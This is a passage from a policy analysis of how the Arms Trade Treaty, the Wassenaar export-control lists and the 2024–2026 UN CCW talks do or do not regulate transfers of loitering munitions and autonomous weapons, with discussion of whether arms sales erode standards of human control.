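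Campaigners for the treaty thought its list of weapons was too short and out of date when governments adopted it. *ATT Scope* (2026), the Control Arms coalition's statement to the March meeting, traces seven of the eight categories to the 1991 Register. It warns that autonomous weapons, some uncrewed systems and directed-energy weapons such as lasers may fall outside the treaty, "depending on individual states' interpretations".

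The Control Arms statement is right that the treaty does not cover the Kargu-2, but too broad about autonomous weapons in general, since the treaty covers the Harpy. The statement also lists mortars under 75 millimetres as uncontrolled, which is doubtful. The Register names them as light weapons, so the treaty's eighth category should include them. Control Arms may have meant mortar bombs, although Article 3 would normally cover those.

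The opposing view is that broad categories still apply as technology changes, and national lists can supply the detail. The "combat aircraft" category never required a pilot on board, and experts who reviewed the Register recently reaffirmed that crewed and uncrewed systems both count if they meet the description. A country can also update its own list without amending a treaty. The Republic of the Philippines' *Challenges related to the Scope of the Treaty* (2026) describes a national process in which legislation establishes the list, a committee amends it, and the entries for ATT items follow changes in the EU's Common Military List.

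Many parties have nothing comparable. El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo told the March meeting that they were still building a consolidated list, about ten years after the treaty took effect. Article 4 requires all parties to regulate parts and components, but Control Arms (2026), in its comments on the papers for the August conference, counts only 53 that do, or 45 per cent. Most of the 53 belong to the EU or to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. National lists therefore keep the treaty current for governments that already had good export controls, but do much less for the rest, where a common minimum would matter.

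Parties have been able to propose formal amendments to the treaty since December 2020, and if consensus fails, three-quarters of those voting can adopt one. An amendment would bind only the states that accepted it, so a government that prefers the narrow reading could decline it.

### From the March meeting to the August conference

In March 2026 the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation began its first in-depth discussion of the treaty's scope. According to its *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), some delegations raised AI and the blurring of civilian and military technology. Others cautioned against "overfocusing" on new technology when small arms, parts and components were still the priority for many states. That objection is reasonable for a country whose police face rifles rather than loitering munitions and whose export office may have only two staff.

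Britain also briefed the group on the recent review of the Register. The experts who carried out the review had found that small uncrewed boats with advanced capabilities fall outside the current warship category, but they did not agree on any concrete changes. Unless the Register changes, parties that take their definitions from it have no new wording to adopt.

The most practical proposal was an informal group of specialists who would compare published control lists and recommend improvements. Several delegations supported it in March, but at the May meeting others worried that it would duplicate existing work and overburden small delegations. The chair, Colonel Philippe Lejeune of France, suggested postponing the decision. The July version of the report by the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation records that he also responded to comments on dual-use technology by reminding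 delegations that the treaty applies to conventional arms.

The Philippines tried to get more from the annual conference, held in Geneva on August 24–28. Its *Proposed Language on Drones, Autonomous Drones, and Emerging Technologies* (2026) would have had the parties recognise that loitering munitions and increasingly autonomous systems may present new challenges. It also encouraged them to compare how they apply the treaty to "enabling software". The text created no duties, and one paragraph affirmed that discussing drones did not expand the treaty's categories.

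None of it reached the outcome document. The ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) asks the working group to continue discussing scope, control lists and the "potential utility" of the informal group, and to take existing export control regimes into account. The conference thus postponed even deciding whether to set up the informal group, which could only make recommendations. Control Arms had warned that calls for continued dialogue without decisions would leave the agenda broad and directionless.

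The next conference, in August 2027, is due to adopt a five-year strategy for the treaty. Britain proposed the strategy and will preside over the conference, so it will have some opportunity to put the treaty's scope on the programme. However, the last conference warned that unpaid contributions put future meetings at risk.

### What the Wassenaar lists add

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the most relevant existing regime. Its 42 members agree on two lists, one of military goods and one of dual-use goods, and each member controls the listed items under its own law. The Missile Technology Control Regime concentrates on range and payload, so it leaves out most loitering munitions.

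Wassenaar's military list covers uncrewed aircraft designed or modified for military use, with no minimum range or weight. It also covers their launchers, control equipment and specially designed parts. Exporting a Kargu-2 needs a licence under this list, regardless of how the ATT is interpreted. The dual-use list adds many civilian drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight, mainly those that can stay in the air for at least an hour.

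The military list has separate entries for software and technology. The software entry includes programs specially designed or modified to operate a listed weapon, and an update that lets a military drone recognise tanks fits that description well. The lists exempt the minimum code needed to run or repair an item already licensed, but code that adds a new ability to find targets goes far beyond that minimum. General image-recognition software is harder to classify, because a company can say it designed the program for security cameras.

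Wassenaar also includes some suppliers that the ATT doesn't bind, notably the United States, Türkiye, Ukraine and Russia. China, Iran and the UAE are not members. Israel isn't either, but says it follows the Wassenaar lists. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and its lists determine only which exports need a licence, so each government still decides which ones to refuse. The United States controls its weapon software under rules much like these, but its published notices for Taiwan's munitions include no condition on human approval.

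Members can change the lists only by consensus, and Western governments blame Russia, which is a member, for blocking many proposed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some members have responded by agreeing on controls among themselves and writing them into national law, and in 2025 the EU added items to its dual-use list that the regimes had failed to adopt. This keeps controls up to date in those countries, but an exporter may now need a licence in one member state and not in another.

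The deadlock probably weakens controls on military drones less than controls on new civilian technology, since the existing entries on military aircraft and software are broad and remain in force. It could still affect countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The EU's military list closely follows Wassenaar's, so the Philippines, which relies on the EU list to keep its own up to date, may also get fewer updates.

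### Which suppliers the treaty binds

By August 2026 the treaty had 118 parties and 25 signatories that had not ratified it. Most of the main suppliers of the weapons discussed here are not among the parties:

| Status | Suppliers | Transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Party | China | Armed drones for the Gulf and Africa |
| Party | Germany, France, Britain | Helsing drones for Ukraine, the Diamond, AUKUS technology |
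| Party | Poland, Estonia | The Warmate, LendurAI's autonomy software |
| Signed, not ratified | Israel, Türkiye | Harpy and Harop, Kargu-2 and TB2 |
| Signed, not ratified | Ukraine, UAE | Drone Deals, alleged supplies to Sudan |
| Signed, but has renounced ratification | United States | Switchblade, Altius, Phoenix Ghost |
| Never signed | Iran, Russia | The Shahed and its derivatives |

Under general treaty law, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it should not defeat the treaty's purpose. This duty is vague and hard to enforce. The United States ended its duty under the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2019, when it notified the UN that it did not intend to become a party.

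The weapons in these cases that can most plausibly be called autonomous include Israel's Harpy, Türkiye's Kargu-2 and Russia's V2U. Rewriting Article 2 to include every loitering munition would not have required any of those governments to assess an export, because none of them is a party to the treaty. This is the best argument for focusing on new members instead of new categories. However, a clearer list would immediately affect European exporters, which are selling more of these weapons.

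China, which joined the treaty in 2020, is a test of what it achieves when it does apply. China must assess the risk of diversion before each new export of listed weapons to the UAE. According to evidence from Amnesty International, the UAE has already passed Chinese-made weapons on to Sudan. If China has made such assessments, it has not published them, and the treaty doesn't require it to.

At the March meeting, several delegations expressed concern about Sudan and called for compliance with the UN embargo, but the meeting made no recommendation. The UAE attended the August conference as a signatory. That status also allows it to attend the treaty's closed forum for exchanging information about diversion, even though it is the suspected source of diverted arms.

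### What the parties report

Every party must report its listed arms exports and imports by May 31 each year. By March 2026, 68 per cent had done so for 2024, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair’s Report to CSP12* (2026). The figure will probably rise, since late reports have lifted the rate for 2021 from 62 to 72 per cent. Newer parties also bring the 2024 rate down, since it was 83 per cent among the 61 states that owed a report for 2015.

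Only 63 per cent of parties have submitted every report they owe, though 85 per cent have submitted the first, in which a new party describes its laws and control list. Only seven states have ever updated that first report, so an outsider often can't tell whether a country's list now covers loitering munitions.

States may also share a report only with other parties, and have done so for 31 per cent of the reports submitted. If that share holds for 2024, fewer than half of all parties have published a report for the year. Public reports may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information.

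Buyers' import reports can partly make up for missing export reports from suppliers outside the treaty. Croatia is a party, so it must report its TB2 drones as imports even though Türkiye has no duty to report the export. This works for large drones, but a state that classes its small loitering munitions as munitions doesn't have to report them.

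## Transfers in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and what sales do to norms

The Arms Trade Treaty doesn't mention autonomy, but the UN talks on autonomous weapons had a draft clause on transferring them for a time. States hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel and Türkiye have stayed out of the Arms Trade Treaty but belong to the CCW, so a CCW rule on transfers could cover suppliers that the Arms Trade Treaty doesn't. However, the CCW's parties decide by consensus, which gives each of those suppliers a veto.

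### What the clause said

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had the task of drafting elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group's Chair, Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 18 version, provides that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" any LAWS whose use would inevitably break the laws of war. An exception lets states keep, acquire or transfer such weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, but only as many as they need, and they must destroy them afterwards.

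The clause would probably not have stopped any of the sales described in earlier sections. It applied only to weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and almost any munition has some lawful use. A Harpy, for example, can attack a military radar in an empty desert. The clause also did not cover lawful weapons sold to a reckless buyer, which is the usual worry about exports, or to a buyer that passes weapons on to a militia.

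The clause could still have been useful, because a government can't refrain from selling unlawful weapons unless it first checks whether they are lawful. It therefore implied a legal review by the seller as well as the buyer. Another paragraph in the December text prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Together, the two paragraphs would have called into question the sale of a munition with a recognition model that the company's own engineers couldn't predict.

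At an online meeting in January 2026, some participants called the exception a loophole, according to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. In den Bosch replied that he had taken it from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which lets its members keep a few of the banned weapons for similar purposes. Others pointed out that the convention bans a whole class of weapons and requires states to report what they keep, while the draft had no such reporting requirement. This gap would have mattered for transfers, because a shipment labelled "for countermeasures" looks much like any other.

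### How the clause disappeared

The Chair issued a new rolling text in June 2026 and copied it into a draft report on July 7, according to machine-generated transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treated paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft as prohibitions, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep all four.

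On the morning of September 3, with a day and a half left in the final session, den Bosch circulated a revision without the old paragraph 34. According to the United Nations transcript, he said he had removed it because some delegations could not accept "shall", which implied treaty language, while "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". He acknowledged that the subject might return in future negotiations.

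The reactions that afternoon confirm that this was the transfer clause. In the United Nations transcript, Ireland regretted losing the paragraph on "manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring", the exact December wording. Germany and Chile described the paragraph in similar terms.

The choice between "shall" and "should" only partly explains the deletion. Other paragraphs used "must", which the United States said it could accept where a paragraph reflected a current legal obligation. For another paragraph, it suggested "need to" instead. In den Bosch could have tried "need to" for transfers, and New Zealand thought the substance could still be kept. The harder problem was probably that states disagree on whether international law already forbids such transfers. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty have accepted some prohibitions on transfers, but several of the largest exporters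 have not.

Ten delegations expressed regret or concern about the deletion: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. Germany's objection stands out because the country pays for and licenses AI-guided drones for Ukraine. Its ambassador said for the record that Germany still considered these issues "an integral part" of future negotiations. But he said the deletion would not stop Germany from joining consensus, and none of the other nine threatened to block the report over it.

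### Armenia, India and Russia on transfers

On the same morning, Armenia said it attached importance to the "responsible transfer" of military technology with autonomous capabilities and would have welcomed some mention of the risks of transfer and diversion. It asked for further work on the issue but did not propose wording.

Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces with Harops in 2020, so Armenia has a clear reason to raise the subject. A rule against diversion would not have helped Armenia, because Azerbaijan bought the Harops openly from Israel and used them itself. Armenia would have needed a rule requiring Israel to consider how Azerbaijan was likely to use the weapons, which is closer to what "responsible transfer" suggests.

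India, which owns both the Harpy and the Harop, proposed adding a measure to "prevent diversion, theft or illicit acquisition" of LAWS. Russia proposed restoring a passage the group had agreed on in 2019, which says states should consider risks including proliferation and acquisition by terrorist groups. South Korea thought that passage could replace a different paragraph and would also address India's concern.

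| Proposal | What it would ask of an exporter | Outcome on September 3 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 clause | Don't transfer weapons that can't be used lawfully | Deleted |
| Armenia's request | Address the risks of transfer and diversion | No text; left for future work |
| India's measure | Keep weapons away from unauthorised users | Set aside for later |
| Russia's 2019 passage | Consider the risk of proliferation | Set aside for later |

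A large exporter could easily accept India's and Russia's proposals, because both concern weapons that reach terrorists or thieves and neither would restrict sales to governments. But the proposals show that an exporter can oppose new limits on autonomous weapons and still want to discuss where the weapons go.

The group settled the final text behind closed doors, and UNODA lists no published draft between the September 3 revision and the final report. The clause almost certainly did not come back. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch did not include transfers among the main subjects he listed when he presented the adopted report a week later. Austria complained at the same meeting that "important paragraphs" had gone. Paragraph numbers that Türkiye cited on September 4 also suggest that deletions or mergers had shortened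 the text by at least two paragraphs overnight. A few words on diversion, like India's, could have gone into a sub-paragraph, but there is no sign that they did.

### Other paragraphs that affect buyers

Some of the disputes over other paragraphs matter more to the arms trade than the transfer clause did. Under the December text, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. That would include, for example, a software update that a buyer receives two years after the munitions. On September 3 the United States said it could not accept the sub-paragraph on modifications. Britain supported a review in principle but thought the wording confused the legality of the update with the legality of using the updated weapon.

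The United States also wanted to delete a sub-paragraph requiring these weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable, though it was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported the deletion and objected especially to "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the word set. A specialist from Nottingham University defined traceability as recording a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that somebody can reconstruct them. Investigators lacked such a record for the Kargu-2 in Libya. Pakistan argued that accountability was impossible without traceability.

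On September 4, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, said that the report created no new legal obligations and did not require anyone to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The draft had not clearly required suppliers to hand over code. But a buyer can hardly carry out a serious legal review of a recognition model without some access to test results or data, and Türkiye's statement gives its companies a reason to refuse that access.

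The report's definition of an autonomous weapon is more useful. In den Bosch recorded that it depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. A munition with an autonomous mode therefore counts even if the seller expects crews to fly it by hand. A weapon also counts if people choose only a class of targets and the software picks among them, as the Harpy's does with radars. Licensing officials could work with this definition, since they can examine a weapon's modes before it leaves the country but can't observe how a buyer's crews will use it. The definition would not help them with a mode the maker adds later.

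The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of September 5. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down" but notes that it left open the possibility of stronger action in November.

### The November conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the report. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). About a dozen states wanted to finish negotiations in one year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a protocol, Jurist reports.

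The majority gave way in stages during the last night. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Around two in the morning, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to that verb and to including these measures. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

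The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will decide at the end whether to recommend a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", and it does go further than the previous mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But the consensus rule matters more than the wording, because it would have let Russia or the United States block a protocol even if the mandate had said "negotiate" instead of "elaborate".

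Russia and the United States oppose a treaty for different reasons. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for further prohibitions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States favours voluntary norms. In March it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Løvold blames both countries for the outcome, but by his account Russia made the decisive objections on the last night. Israel sided with the United States on traceability in September, but its position on the mandate is less clear from these accounts.

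Support for a treaty has grown, but the counts aren't all comparable. Varella reports that the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from more than 40 to more than 70 during one week in March, partly because a group of African states joined. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) also counted more than 70, of which 66 were parties to the convention. Its November total of 98 is a looser measure because it includes states that were only "open to" a binding instrument.

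The transfer clause could return under the new mandate, and Germany and Ireland have said they want transfers included. Any exporter could block it again. Løvold expects states that are serious about limits to look for another forum. A treaty made elsewhere would probably not bind Russia or the United States, but it could still affect their exports. If it followed the December clause, which covered acquiring weapons as well as transferring them, a buyer that joined would have to refuse the banned weapons even if the seller had not joined.

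### The voluntary agreements

The voluntary agreements don't fill the gap. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Under the declaration, states should review the legality of their military AI, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. It sets no conditions on exports, so a government could comply fully at home and still sell its weapons to a buyer that does no testing.

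The declaration also calls for endorsing states to promote its measures to others, and an arms sale would be a good opportunity. But the American notices to Congress in 2024 and 2025 about selling loitering munitions to Taiwan don't mention the declaration.

The other voluntary process is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third took place in Spain in February 2026 and produced an agreement called Pathways to Action. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed it, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States, China, Israel and Russia did not sign. Hiebert writes that the agreement built on earlier summits and on an expert report that called for human responsibility from design to use. These principles are for a state's own forces, and Hiebert mentions no rule on sales.

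SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to align the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI. Arms transfers would be a natural subject for both, because the same exporter may sell a munition to one country and targeting software to another. Neither process has adopted a specific rule for either kind of sale yet.

### The argument that sales lower the standard

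Bode and Watts argue in their 2023 study of loitering munitions that, without agreed rules, what armed forces already do may be the main influence on what counts as acceptable human control. An army buys a munition that gives its operator a certain role, then writes drills and trains crews around that role. Other armies buy similar weapons and copy the drills. After some years, a quick look at a video before the software completes the attack may seem a normal form of human control. Diplomats then hesitate to demand more, because a stricter rule would outlaw weapons that their own forces use.

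Bode and Watts catalogued 24 models of loitering munitions and examined how armed forces had used these weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Their open sources are better evidence of what the weapons can do than of how operators use them, and the 24 models are prominent ones rather than a random sample.

The study also has no measure of human judgement before loitering munitions arrived, so it cannot show that judgement declined. The direction of any change depends on what the munitions replaced. A Harop's operator sees the target, unlike an artillery crew firing at map coordinates, so buying Harops may have improved judgement in individual strikes for an army that previously relied on artillery. But the same operator may have less time and information than a pilot who circles over one house for hours before firing.

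Some evidence still supports the argument. In the 2020 war, Azerbaijan appears to have widened its targets from radars and missile launchers to vehicles and soldiers. The UN text also moved toward allowing more kinds of targets. The ICRC had wanted autonomous weapons limited to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, which software might attack after the bus has returned to ordinary service. The July draft did not contain this limit, though the ICRC says earlier versions did. The draft also left out the ban the ICRC wanted on autonomous weapons that target people.

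That parallel doesn't show that practice in Nagorno-Karabakh caused the limit to disappear from a draft in Geneva. Türkiye's statement of September 4 is better evidence because it links a state's weapons to its diplomacy more directly. Türkiye said the report does not require constant human control at every phase and permits autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised. In October, the Turkish army watched one operator control 20 Kargus, which would be hard to reconcile with a stricter reading of the report.

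The definition in the September report is evidence against the argument that long use makes autonomy acceptable. The Harpy should be the strongest case for that argument, because it has been on the market since the 1990s, but the definition still covers weapons that, like the Harpy, search for a class of targets and pick one. The group considered but did not adopt proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function, which might have excluded more weapons. After three decades of sales, states still call such weapons autonomous, although most are still willing to tolerate them.

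### What a supplier can send with the weapon

The opposing argument is that exports can raise standards. A supplier with careful rules can train the buyer's crews, share its legal reviews and build limits into the weapon. If it refuses to sell, the buyer may get a similar munition from a supplier that does none of this.

Limits built into the weapon are the easiest to find. Crews who fly the Harop or Helsing's HX-2 must have a person confirm the target, following a procedure chosen by designers in another country. But the effect seems limited to the individual weapon. A Ukrainian manufacturer says that other drones went to the front without this step, and there is no sign that the HX-2's German design changed what Ukraine allows in other weapons.

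Training is common, but there is little evidence that it spreads restraint. Lessons in flying a munition and replacing its battery don't spread a norm about when to fire it. Under its 2015 drone export policy, the United States asked buyers to train operators in ways that reduce the risk of unintended injury. Taiwan's Switchblade package also includes training, but no public evaluation shows whether crews trained this way reject more doubtful targets than others do.

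AUKUS is the clearest case of a supplier changing a partner's law. Australia tightened its export controls before the United States exempted it from most licence requirements. This suggests that a supplier can get legal reform in return for access if it wants the reform enough to ask. But suppliers have mostly asked for secrecy, and the condition on Australia likewise protected American technology from outsiders and did not address how much control a person must have over a strike.

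A dispute within the United States shows how a powerful buyer can respond to a supplier's limits. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its AI models for fully autonomous weapons, at least until the models were reliable enough. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", and OpenAI agreed to supply models instead. The new contract's reported wording, quoted by Varella, bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons in any case where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it largely decides how strict that limit is. A small country would find it harder to punish a supplier, but it could also look for one with fewer conditions.

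The argument also depends on the supplier's standards being high and staying high. The United States was among more than 60 countries that endorsed the summit document on military AI in Seoul in 2024. By early 2026, it had refused to sign the successor document, and its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Buyers who train with American forces will learn whatever those forces currently practise.

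### What buyers' votes can and can't show

Most Harpy and Harop customers are more reluctant than other states to accept limits on autonomous weapons, as would be expected if owning these weapons made governments less willing to do so. In November 2023, 164 states voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Among the customers, India voted against it, China and Türkiye abstained, and South Korea voted in favour.

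In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 39 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) names all 39, including Chile, a suspected buyer of the Harpy. The known buyers of the two munitions (China, India, South Korea, Türkiye and Azerbaijan) are not among them.

This is a correlation among six countries, and it has a simpler explanation than the purchases influencing diplomatic positions. China, India, South Korea and Türkiye have large armed forces, ambitious arms industries and dangerous neighbours. Those conditions would lead a government both to buy loitering munitions and to resist rules against them. Israel sold China its Harpys in the 1990s, before the UN talks began, so China's position in the talks can't have caused that purchase. But a rivalry that lasts for decades could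 easily explain both the purchase and the position.

The states that supported the joint statement are also a problem for the theory. They include Germany and France, where companies make AI-enabled munitions, and Italy, which flies armed Reapers. Pakistan signed four months after it said Indian Harops had attacked its cities. Being attacked might have influenced Pakistan, but it had been calling for a ban since 2013.

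Changes within one country are more informative, because its geography and rivals stay much the same. Between 2024 and 2026, a new administration took office and American policy on military AI shifted sharply, without any comparable change in the weapons that American forces owned. In that case at least, domestic politics rather than the weapons seems to have changed the norm.

Doctrine would be better evidence than votes, since a government can vote for restraint at the UN and train its crews differently. Hardly any of the buyers publish their rules for operators of loitering munitions. To find out whether a purchase led a buyer to relax its rules, researchers would need its instructions from before and after the purchase, and some record of how often operators reject a target the software proposes. They would also need to check whether similar countries that bought nothing had relaxed their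 rules anyway.

STM's unnamed European customer for the Kargu could provide a useful test. Its army will use a Turkish munition, but the country belongs to NATO and the European Union, and its allies there often hold stricter views on human control than Türkiye does. If its rules require an operator to inspect every target, its own policy will have mattered more than the weapon's design. If it adopts one operator for 20 drones because STM demonstrated the system that way, that will be much stronger evidence for Bode and Watts's argument than sales brochures are.
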